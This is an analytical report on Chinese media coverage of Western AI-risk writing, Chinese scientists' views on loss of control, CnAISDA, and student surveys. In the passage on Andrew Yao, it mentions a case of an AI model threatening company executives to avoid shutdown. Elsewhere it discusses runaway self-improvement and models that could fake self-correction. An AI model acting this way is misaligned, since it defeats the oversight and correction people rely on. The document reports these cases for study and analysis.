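Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a large Chinese financial news provider, made a much more precise cut. It published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party. In the original, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, ranks four kinds of actor that might use AI to seize power, starting with the one he fears most:

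1. the Chinese Communist Party
2. democracies that are competitive in AI
3. other non-democratic countries with large data centres
4. AI companies

The missing paragraph is the first entry in Amodei's list of dangerous actors, and without it the list begins with democracies. In that entry, he writes that the Chinese Communist Party has "hands down the clearest path" to totalitarian rule through AI, mentions its surveillance of the Uyghurs and supports Chinese dissidents.

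According to Duff, the rest of the essay remained intact. If that includes Amodei's demand that nobody sell chips or chip-making tools to the party, Chinese readers could learn that he wanted to restrict their industry, but not his main reason.

Other editors kept the argument but removed the names. A translation from a Chinese headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities", which could also mean the Pentagon. A summary by the account 硅星GenAI mentioned "misuse for seizing power" without saying whose misuse. The summary is accurate, since Amodei begins by discussing the danger in general, but it leaves out whom he worries about most.

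Such omissions may help explain a conversation that Irene Zhang describes in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). At a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, a Chinese attendee who read research papers and had spent years working close to AI was baffled to hear why Amodei wants export controls: powerful AI will greatly increase national power, so democracies should have it first. The man asked whether there was really nothing more to it. Zhang thinks Chinese observers find it hard to believe that Americans hold such convictions sincerely. The attendee may also have read about Amodei mainly in Chinese and never come across the argument.

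About 26 of the 61 sources mentioned US-China competition, including roughly 16 on "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay. The other ten or so make up about half of the 19 sources on the other two texts, so the low figure for Amodei's essay is the exception. This may be partly because his essay is easier to summarise without China. "AI 2027" is a story about a race, whereas Amodei also writes at length about jobs and about AI systems themselves. It may also be because he is much ruder about the party.

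### Self-censorship, taste or instruction?

Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts themselves. The English originals were freely available in China, and some sources discussed the passages about China openly, which would be odd if the authorities had ordered everyone to avoid them. He adds that readers of tech media may be more interested in technology than in geopolitics.

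Chinese writers sometimes admit to self-censorship. In a WeChat post of 13 September 2026, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that AI might lead to communism and much better lives for everyone, then broke off, explaining in brackets that he was worried the passage would not get past the censors. Others take precautions. According to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, the blogger Liu Wei wrote about Chinese spies stealing model weights but used a nickname for China, "East Big" (东大). An author on the developers' site Juejin called the AI 2027 scenario "a science fiction article" and covered the theft, the race and even Taiwan. Both may have been safer than a large outlet, since Liu Wei possibly lives abroad and the Juejin post had only 24 views.

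Some evidence from Taiwan, where mainland censors have no power, suggests that such omissions can also be a matter of taste. A reader who commented on the study had summarised "AI 2027" in a column for the magazine *Business Weekly*. The reader warned that governments and companies racing to beat their competitors could lose control of AI by 2030, but left out the scenario's Chinese company and the stolen weights, much as AI Era did. A short column has to leave out most of a 71-page report, so omitting China is not a reliable sign of fear.

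One apparent example of censorship in the study may be better explained by length. An account on the video site Bilibili posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. The missing part includes a section called "Race with China", but the account posted only the first four sections, in order, so it also left out a harmless section on whether superintelligence could transform science.

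Wall Street News published nearly all of a very long essay and removed one paragraph, the one a Chinese censor would be most likely to object to, so length can't explain the cut. Many summaries of "AI 2027" left out the spies, and a lack of interest doesn't easily explain that, since they are one of the livelier parts of the plot. One reader of the study suggested that an editor might cut talk of "stealing weights" to please Chinese readers, because it strikes them as more "China bad" noise and offends their pride in the country's technology.

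The evidence for a direct order is weakest, although the authorities do give such orders. When microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and immortality, Chinese authorities asked media platforms to retract the video, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026). An order about the four AI texts would probably have left traces, such as articles disappearing from many sites at once or several outlets switching to the same wording. But the Chinese versions differ from one another, and many remained online.

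However, an instruction can be a general rule that names no particular article. Editors in China know that attacks on the party are forbidden, so one who cuts such an attack without being asked is still following a rule. Self-censorship and instruction are hard to separate in such cases, and the difference hardly matters for the paragraph about the party.

Copying also makes the percentages less reliable than they look. Several early items gave the length of "AI 2027" as 76 pages instead of 71, repeating the mistake in AI Era's headline, which suggests that their writers worked from each other's summaries. One cautious editor at AI Era could therefore account for the same omission in several places, including *The Paper*. Duff counted sources, and far fewer people may have independently decided to leave China out.

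Chinese media can discuss the rivalry with the United States. In February 2026, a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation, and according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, commentators on the news sites Guancha and 36Kr responded at length. Many called Anthropic a thief crying thief, because it had trained its own models on other people's data. A year earlier, Chinese engineers and investors had discussed Amodei's comments on DeepSeek in private WeChat groups. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reports that many of them thought he was not entirely wrong, but that he had left out important facts and came across as small-minded. Editors evidently could write about the rivalry when they had a complaint against the Americans. So censorship doesn't explain every omission in the 57 percent of sources that didn't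 mention the rivalry, but it very probably explains the removal of criticism of the party.

Several kinds of evidence would help distinguish between the explanations. Interviews with editors, like those Wang did at official newspapers, would be the most direct. Researchers could also compare successive versions of one article. In the case of "AI 2027", the order of publication suggests that the China entries were already missing when the text reached a state-owned outlet. A baseline from countries without censorship would be the most useful addition, because it would show how often an ordinary summary leaves out China. One reader of the early study asked for the same analysis of Western coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares six countries, not including China, and finds that attention to most kinds of AI risk varies between them.

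### Did the state have a narrative of its own?

In May 2026 Duff concluded from his results that China had "no coherent, state-led narrative" about transformative AI. He had found that the essays were freely accessible, that major tech and finance outlets covered them, and that the coverage was not systematically political. He saw this as an opening for Western ideas, because the people who write for AI Era and Synced may influence policymakers and the staff of Chinese AI companies. Their influence is a guess, although he supports it with Sheehan's research on how Chinese academics and journalists bring foreign debates into the regulatory process.

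Free access is weak evidence that China's leaders do not yet treat human-level AI as a matter of national security. One reader of the early study pointed out that the Chinese firewall works from a list of banned sites, and that even popular new sites can take months to be added. A site for one American forecast may have been too obscure for anyone to ban. Another reader suggested that the censors could tell a prediction from a call to action and saw some use in letting people read it. The study proposes watching for tighter and more uniform censorship as a sign that the leaders' view has changed. But a third reader objected that they might already take human-level AI very seriously and keep their discussions off the public internet.

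The near absence of official outlets from Duff's sample shows that they mostly ignored these four texts, but not that they ignored the subject. *People's Daily* published its conversation with Zeng Yi about the dangers of superintelligence in the same month that Amodei's essay appeared.

Duff's claim about the tone of the coverage is better supported, if it is limited to articles about the texts. Articles about Anthropic as a company were political well before May, as the reaction to the distillation charge shows. The most generous of these articles that ChinaTalk quotes, a column on Guancha, said Amodei's core argument was that highly capable AI is inherently dangerous, not that "a particular country is dangerous". A reader of the Wall Street News translation might well have concluded the same. The full essay, however, puts the party first among the threats and calls stopping it from taking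 the lead an "existential imperative".

Official hostility to Anthropic became clear over the summer. The industry ministry publicly called the company's programming tool, Claude Code, a security risk. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had become a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". Two weeks later, Amodei called for a slowdown and *Global Times* attacked his proposal. These texts amount to an official story about one American company. They don't establish what the state thinks about the danger of AI, and official writers still disagreed about that danger in the autumn.

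The tech community's view of Amodei had soured by then too. In the post where he worried about the censors, Liu Shengyu also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Irene Zhang found that Huxiu, 36Kr and the state-owned Yicai covered the post sympathetically, and that users of Zhihu and the social app Xiaohongshu overwhelmingly supported Liu. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism. Liu himself expected AI to match his own work within a year and felt he had no choice but to join a cruel arms race.

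Duff's study could not have predicted this reaction, because editors had often removed the parts most offensive to Chinese readers from the texts that received sympathetic coverage. In January, editors could leave China out of Amodei's essay and still have a long and interesting article about AI. Amodei's September proposal included specific measures to slow China down, and commentators put those measures first.

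## What do senior Chinese scientists and scholars say about the danger?

Some senior Chinese scientists were writing about machines that could surpass people years before the American essays on superintelligence reached WeChat. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that would match or exceed the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one by imitating the brain in hardware or software. Such a machine would have faster parts than a brain, never need rest, and be able to improve itself. Huang hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but he admitted nobody yet knew "whether we'll encounter angels or devils".

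Huang now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research laboratory. In Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the researcher Karson Elmgren examined statements by Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. Zhou directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also state-backed, and Zhang helped found the field of AI in China at Tsinghua University in 1978. All three think AI could become dangerous, but they differ on why and on what to do about it.

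### Slow down, or build better defences?

Huang has supported both a pause and faster work on defences. He signed the pause letter in 2023, and in a mid-2025 interview he credited it with delaying GPT-5. Elmgren finds that implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview, Huang said the right response to the danger was to speed up defences, not to slow AI down. Asked whether pursuing capability and safety together was a contradiction, he played on the Chinese word for contradiction, which combines "spear" and "shield". He said people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt the spear for fear that it is too sharp.

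That argument assumes somebody knows how to build the shield, and Huang's earlier work gives reasons for doubt. In a 2021 paper, he and six co-authors named three sources of danger from artificial general intelligence: models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an AI "consciousness" that may be uncontrollable. Elmgren found the list close to Western ones but the remedies muddled. In some passages "consciousness" is a human-like ability to learn that researchers should develop, and in others it is what lets an AI escape control. Huang and his co-authors first proposed giving AI human values through evolutionary algorithms, which breed better programs from many variants, but then decided that this would be extremely difficult and that only a complete copy of a human brain would work.

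Huang has called for spending as much on addressing AI's risks as on developing it, though he doubts this will happen. His own academy has not produced much safety research, according to Logogram. His timetable makes the preference for defenses easier to understand. In 2024 he expected AI to match everything people can do in about twenty years, whereas the American essays that Duff studied predict superintelligence within a few years.

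Zhou Bowen says safety should improve as fast as capability, and he thinks researchers have neglected it. In his "AI-45° Law", balanced progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. There is no agreed unit for comparing a gain in safety with a gain in capability, so two people could disagree about which side of the line a model is on.

According to Concordia AI, Zhou proposed a more specific scheme in July 2025, with five levels of general AI and safety standards for each. A level 4 system would outperform 99 percent of human experts in many fields, and Zhou said it should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities". This seems to mean that the system would examine and correct its own behaviour, though a system that had learned to deceive people could presumably fake that too.

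Elmgren also criticises Zhou's roadmap to safe general intelligence for listing some research goals as if they were finished tools. One is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings. But Zhou has put more resources behind his views than Huang has. His laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing severe risks, and a companion report tested 18 leading models for warning signs such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons.

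### Three accounts of losing control

At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Zhang Bo said people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines approached human intelligence. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He divides AI into three generations. The first followed rules that experts wrote by hand, and was rigid. The second learns from data, which makes it more capable but also fragile and hard to explain or control. The third, still to come, should combine knowledge with data and fix these faults.

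Zhang Bo was talking about neural networks that engineers cannot reliably direct, which is a different problem from a machine taking power. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons, and worried more about bias and deepfake fraud. He wanted laws against deliberate misuse, and thorough testing and supervision to prevent accidents. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress their faults.

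However, he also argues more generally that a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent, so nobody can make one that is both intelligent and completely obedient. If so, better engineering can reduce the danger but never remove it. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which Elmgren thinks he means something like long-term goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan. He has also speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would require giving it self-awareness. That sounds close to the quality he fears, and he has not explained how the two differ.

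Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a more familiar account of runaway AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. He said AI was already showing a capacity to improve itself, and that once it directed its own training it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also said that a company or country might gain a temporary advantage by deploying AI quickly, but would probably weaken human oversight. Only one of his slides was about safety, but his argument against haste applies to China as much as to the United States.

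Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI three months before his speech. The official summary of that session included the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" and mentioned systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, language that Xi and Qing Yuan used again in 2026. The summary doesn't include what Zheng told the leaders, so it is unclear whether he warned them about self-improving AI. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly on the safety of advanced AI before July, and he may equally have taken up the subject because the leaders had shown an interest in it.

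Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has used the strongest language. At the same conference in 2024 he said people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought either the nature of the machines or malicious people could bring this about. A year later he supported his warning with a case in which an AI model sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid a shutdown, Daniel Fu reported in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. The case shows how a system might resist people, but not that it could succeed.

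### What the joint statements ask for

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence on the risk of extinction from AI. According to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), more than 370 people had signed by the end of the month, including three Chinese experts: Zeng Yi and two Tsinghua scientists, Zhan Xianyuan and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu. The statement's list of signatories also includes Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of the electronics company HTC.

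Yao and Zhang Yaqin then helped convene a series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* describes the first, held near Oxford in October 2023. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Zhang Yaqin signed the statements from that meeting and the next two, in Beijing and Venice. The fourth meeting produced the Shanghai Consensus, which Hinton signed in 2025.

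| Text | Chinese experts involved | What it asks for or warns of |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun | A pause of at least six months in training the strongest systems |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
| Oxford statement, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
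| Article in *Science*, May 2024 | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan | Warns of misuse on a large scale and an irreversible loss of human control |
| Shanghai Consensus, July 2025 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhu Yibo | Safety assurances, verifiable red lines and safe-by-design research |

Xue Lan is a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, heads Tsinghua's security studies centre. Zhu Yibo co-founded the AI company Stepfun.

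None of these texts obliges a signatory to do anything specific. The extinction statement sets a priority without naming a policy, so signing it does not mean supporting a pause, and Altman and Amodei could sign it and go on building more powerful models. The pause letter was much more demanding, but it would have had little effect on Chinese laboratories in March 2023, when they were still trying to catch up with GPT-4. The Shanghai Consensus could affect Chinese developers more, because it calls for assurances from any company at the frontier, and Zhu runs a company that might have to give them, but it has no deadline and nobody to enforce it.

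### How the scientists got their own institute

The same small group was behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its history in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. They found that some Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risk since at least the late 2010s. This worry entered policy in 2021, when an advisory body that Xue chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms, including one that AI should always stay under human control.

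The idea of an AI safety institute came from abroad. In November 2023 China took part in the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes. At BAAI's conference the following June, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists liked the idea of China having its own. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. It didn't specify the risks, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, but some experts took the decision as encouragement.

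Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September showed a slide with a similar name at the United Nations. CnAISDA settled the matter when it appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI and research groups under the industry ministry. Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the other institutes. That July, at the association's session in Shanghai, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the state planning agency, became the first official to confirm publicly that it had government support.

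The scientists were worried, had foreign contacts and kept pressing. But Singer and colleagues think the government agreed to CnAISDA largely because it wanted to take part in international discussions. It also committed few resources. Britain's institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, whereas in mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no budget or staff of its own. It doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. Their tests cover advice on making dangerous chemicals, but also answers that the government thinks would harm China's image. Sample questions that accompany the national chatbot standard check whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

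### Are the warnings meant for foreigners?

In 2025 Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, told a congressional hearing that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks. A more suspicious view is that the conversation exists but is for show, to make foreigners believe that China is careful. Elmgren replied in Logogram that most of his sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted in English. He argued that if they were meant to deceive foreigners, the attempt was incompetent and mainly influenced opinion at home.

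This answer works well for the three scientists Elmgren studied, especially Huang, whose 2015 article came out eight years before the Bletchley summit. But Elmgren deliberately chose people the Western press had neglected, so naturally they spoke mostly to Chinese listeners. The answer works less well for other scientists. The best-known warnings from Yao, Zeng, Xue and Fu Ying came at international meetings or in English. Zeng, for example, told the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", as quoted by MIRI. Such statements may be just as sincere, but the language argument can't show that they are.

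Warning about AI in Chinese, to a Chinese audience, isn't proof of sincerity either. Elmgren himself thinks some experts take up safety mainly to join what they see as a global class of farsighted technologists, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. Others may want funding or customers. He also notes that intellectuals have the most freedom before the leadership settles on a view. By that reasoning, warnings about loss of control made before Xi's July 2026 speech are better evidence of private conviction than later ones, because after the speech an ambitious professor could repeat the phrase "loss of control" without risk.

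The charge fits CnAISDA better than it fits the scientists. In mid-2025 its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name reverses the order, perhaps because development matters more to officials at home. However, Singer and colleagues reprinted its founding proposal in both languages, and both versions mention AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The request is for "early warning thresholds" for such systems in the English text but only for early warning in the Chinese, which is slightly vaguer.

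Fu Ying's *South China Morning Post* article announcing the association mixed concern with national interest. She called on the great powers to make room for work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She also disagreed with Bengio about open-source AI, arguing that it can be safer than closed systems because more people can find its faults, though she accepted that it may be easier to misuse. She may believe both points, but the second was convenient for Chinese companies, since many leading open-source developers are Chinese.

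### Who gets to define the danger?

Dong Ting, a scholar at Fu Ying's centre, thinks everyone in the debate mixes concern with self-interest. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an essay first published in *China Daily*, begins with Hinton's speech in Shanghai, where scientists and officials from many countries nodded gravely and then went back to competing. Dong asks why the threat doesn't unite them if it is truly a threat to human survival.

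Dong argues that a nuclear weapon has a measurable blast and the climate has measurable indicators, but nobody can prove to everyone whether AI's greatest risk is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence. Countries and companies can therefore promote the definition of the danger that suits them. American talk of "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics builds on its experience as a regulator. Dong applies the same reasoning to China, whose description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. In Dong's view, whoever gets a definition accepted as science gains power over standards, markets and the direction of the technology.

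The essay explains well why a speaker emphasises one danger over another, but a claim can serve somebody's interests and still be true. Dong accepts this, and writes that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks. The essay's solution to the puzzle is less convincing, because measurable dangers didn't prevent the nuclear arms race. Both sides understood what the weapons could do, but each feared falling behind. Countries that agreed completely about superintelligence could still race to build it for the same reason.

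Dong concludes that a single global framework is neither possible nor necessary, and prefers "competitive governance laboratories" in which countries try different rules and learn from the results. That would work for problems such as deepfakes or biased hiring software, where a country can correct a bad rule. It would work much less well for the danger Zeng Yi fears, because if one mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible for everyone, countries might have no chance to learn from it.

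### Doubts about what AI can do

Many of the Chinese experts who are sceptical about AI doubt its usefulness, and have said little about whether it is dangerous. Daniel Fu collected their objections in November 2025. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, said that people generalise from isolated successes without regard to context, and so promise too much. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, thought large models still had a considerable way to go before they could serve as tools of production. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, pointed to heavy investment in AI with no matching rise in productivity across the economy.

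Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences complained instead that provinces were all rushing into the same industry and would end up with excess capacity and bad debts. Xi made a similar point in July 2025, asking whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. We can't infer from either remark what the speaker thinks about losing control of AI, since someone who worries about wasted data centres may or may not also worry about dangerous models.

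Zhu Songchun is easy to misread for the same reason. He called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance" and complained that enthusiasm for large models had pushed basic research aside. But he directs a state-backed programme to develop general intelligence, so he objects to one method, not the goal. Zhang Bo thinks current AI is dangerous partly because it is so poor. Fu's article also includes Yao, who fears AI because he expects it to become very powerful.

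Fu describes doubt about large models as the prevailing view among Chinese experts. The only survey supporting that claim dates from March 2023, before China had released its first AI chatbot, as he acknowledges in a note. Models have improved so much since then that the survey is weak evidence of what experts think now.

Doubt about the danger is harder to find among senior scholars, and it tends to be about how soon the danger will arrive. *AI Safety in China #24*, from Concordia AI, reports that one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general intelligence could lead to loss of control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank's experts could agree with Yao about how bad the outcome would be and still give the opposite advice about what to do this year.

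### The scientists' standing in 2026

Concordia AI released its report *State of AI Safety in China (2026)* on 14 July, three days before Xi's speech. Headlines in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, suggest that the scientists have much to worry about. In May its testers reported that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August they found that their measures of risk had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. By September the internet regulator had flagged loss of control too, along with the use of AI in biology.

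Research has grown as well. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, against about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Comparing single months is weak evidence of a trend, because researchers tend to publish around conference deadlines. Most of the research groups are at universities, and it is unclear how much money reaches independent researchers.

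The scientists have published more papers without gaining much power. Lee (2026) argued in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for an American think tank, that the main Chinese dispute is about control and speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator want to protect the party's command of information, while the planning agency and the industry ministry want rapid adoption of AI. People who worry about frontier risks seem to have far less authority than either side. The officials closest to CnAISDA, for example, come from the agencies that Lee says favor speed.

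In a 2026 interview with the newsletter Pekingnology, Xue Lan said there was little reason to expect more from the United States on AI governance for now, which made Chinese leadership more important. His interviewer pointed out that 29 countries had responded to China's initiative, most of them developing countries whose first concern might be getting access to AI.

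## Do young scholars see the risks differently from official commentary?

Students and junior researchers rarely brief the Politburo or give interviews to *People's Daily*, so there is less evidence of their opinions than of senior scientists'. The best evidence is Nick Corvino and Boshen Li's April 2024 survey of students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Many of their graduates will go on to influential posts.

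### The student survey of April 2024

Corvino and Li collected 1,028 valid responses, about half from each university. They recruited through "Treehole" (树洞), online forums open only to each university's current students. Each respondent received a randomly assigned payment of 3 to 20 yuan (42 cents to $2.80). Students had to give their WeChat ID to be paid, which kept out bots and stopped anyone from answering twice with the same account. Corvino and Li also rejected responses that appeared to come from outside the two universities. About 60 percent of respondents were men, which Corvino and Li think is close to the real ratio, though neither university publishes it.

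| Statement or question | Agree or worried (%) | Disagree or not worried (%) | Neutral or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 7.49 | 12.46 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3 | 6.03 | 8.65 |
| Developers worldwide should pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35.16 | 43.29 | 21 |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.68 | 60.7 | 13.62 |
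| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50 | 32.59 | 17.51 |
| Worry about AI's effects on one's own daily life | 31.2 | 49.12 | 20.13 |
| Worry that AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.32 | 63.71 | 18.97 |

About 178 students, or 17.32 percent, worried about a threat to the human race. If Corvino and Li had drawn a random sample, the 95 percent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.1732 × 0.8268 ÷ 1,028), or about 2.3 percentage points, and the true share at the two universities would probably lie between 15 and 19.6 percent. But the students chose whether to take part. Those who read Treehole and answer a questionnaire about AI may be more interested in the subject than their classmates, or more interested in earning a few yuan, and the margin of error doesn't account for that.

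The 63.71 percent figure is harder to interpret because Corvino and Li asked how worried students were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", but reported the answers as agreement and disagreement. It could include students who thought the danger was real but too distant to worry about.

Half the students expected AI to become more intelligent than people, but only 17 percent worried about a threat to humanity. At least 32 percent of all respondents therefore expected AI to overtake people without reporting this worry, so disbelief in superintelligence can't be the whole reason so few were worried.

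Two of the rankings seem to contradict each other. Students put misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people intended, last on a list of possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI, existential risk was the second most common first choice, after surveillance or loss of privacy (26.64 percent).

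Students can sincerely give both rankings, because one compares AI with other causes of extinction and the other compares existential risk with other harms from AI. Suppose a student thinks AI has a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity and nuclear war a 3 percent chance. That student will rank AI below nuclear war as a cause of extinction, but may find a 1 percent chance of extinction more troubling than the near certainty of biased hiring software. "Existential risk" is also a broader label than "misaligned AI", and could include terrorists who use AI to make a biological weapon. When Corvino and Li counted the full rankings and not only the first choices, existential risk fell to third place, behind misinformation. That would happen if a minority of students cared a lot about it and many others ranked it low.

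Corvino and Li conclude that elite Chinese students worry less about the existential threat from AI than people in Europe and the United States, but their own comparisons are more mixed. In a YouGov poll, 44 percent of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 17 percent of the students were worried. But American adults in another poll, by the research group Rethink Priorities, also ranked AI last among causes of extinction. The students were more worried than those Americans on a question about daily life, which Corvino and Li copied word for word from the Rethink Priorities poll. Among the students, 49 percent worried little or not at all, compared with 72 percent of the Americans.

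### The "strong AI" survey of 2021

An earlier Chinese survey found far more people who saw an existential risk. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023), by Zeng Yi and Sun Kang of the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, reports that 68.41 percent of respondents thought "strong AI", meaning both human-level AI and superintelligence, would pose an existential risk, and 77.13 percent thought people should develop it. If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both views.

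Zeng and Sun published these results in March 2023, but they ran the survey between 18 May and 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They shared the questionnaire in WeChat groups and collected 1,032 valid answers. They also invited 63 distinguished experts through professional bodies, with help from Huang Tiejun. Because few people were discussing strong AI at the time, Zeng and Sun think the answers show what respondents thought before the subject became fashionable. But people who answered a questionnaire from Zeng's circle may already have been interested in such questions.

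In their own words, respondents most often said that strong AI might be uncontrollable. They also feared unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. The distinguished experts worried that strong AI might become self-aware, compete with people for resources or attack those who didn't share its ideology. Among these experts, 72.13 percent saw an existential risk, slightly more than in the whole sample. That percentage matches 44 out of 61 people, a group small enough that the difference could easily be chance.

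The two surveys asked different questions of very different samples, so the gap between 68 percent in this survey and 17 percent among the students in 2024 doesn't show that concern collapsed. Zeng and Sun asked whether a much more powerful kind of AI would pose a risk, and even someone who thought the risk tiny could say yes. Corvino and Li asked about worry. Only 29 percent of Zeng and Sun's respondents were AI scholars or developers, and 38 percent came from outside the sciences and humanities.

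Corvino and Li misreport the dates in this survey. They write that around 90 percent of respondents thought strong AI would only appear "after 2120". In the original, 2050 was the most popular date and "after 2120" came second. The 89.08 percent figure is a running total of everyone who chose any date, including "after 2120". The mistake is understandable, because Zeng and Sun confusingly write in their own summary that around 90 percent of participants "believe after 2120 would be even more promising". Readers who know only Corvino and Li's version would think that almost all Chinese experts considered the danger a century away.

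In several of these surveys, people closer to the technology were less worried about it or expected less of it. Respondents outside AI were more likely than those in the field to see an existential risk from strong AI. Tsinghua students, who said they knew more about AI than those at Peking University, were less likely to expect it to surpass people. In CLAI and CAIEG's April 2023 poll about the pause letter, psychologists and cognitive scientists were the most likely to expect large models to harm society, at 23.52 percent. Specialists may know the limits of their systems better or find it harder to think badly of their own profession. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

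### Young researchers in their own words

In comments on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein, the pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, explained further why colleagues who found AI risk interesting did nothing about it. Lao Mein wrote that people in China "briefly think over, then mostly forget" AI safety, though the idea isn't strange to them. They were put off by its association with effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible, and to which many Western safety researchers belong. Lao Mein had heard Chinese people describe wanting to change the world as a childishly naive reason for going to college.

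A month later, in *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety in China, most of them expatriates, and that fewer than ten did technical work on making AI follow human intentions. As a remedy, Lao Mein proposed paying researchers very well and letting them tell their friends. Lao Mein, who had worked at small companies and had one semester of graduate study, wanted to enter the field but admitted to feeling "a bit lost".

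The Chinese commenter who had given the magazine interview on AI safety disagreed with Lao Mein, writing that China was a big country with diverse views and that many young people there shared values such as equality, freedom and altruism. After the interview, a few readers had contacted the commenter because they were interested in effective altruism or AI safety. But the commenter had not lived in China since 2015 and admitted to being out of touch. Lao Mein knew engineers at small companies, while the commenter heard from people who had chosen to write to someone working on AI safety, so both could be accurately describing the people they knew.

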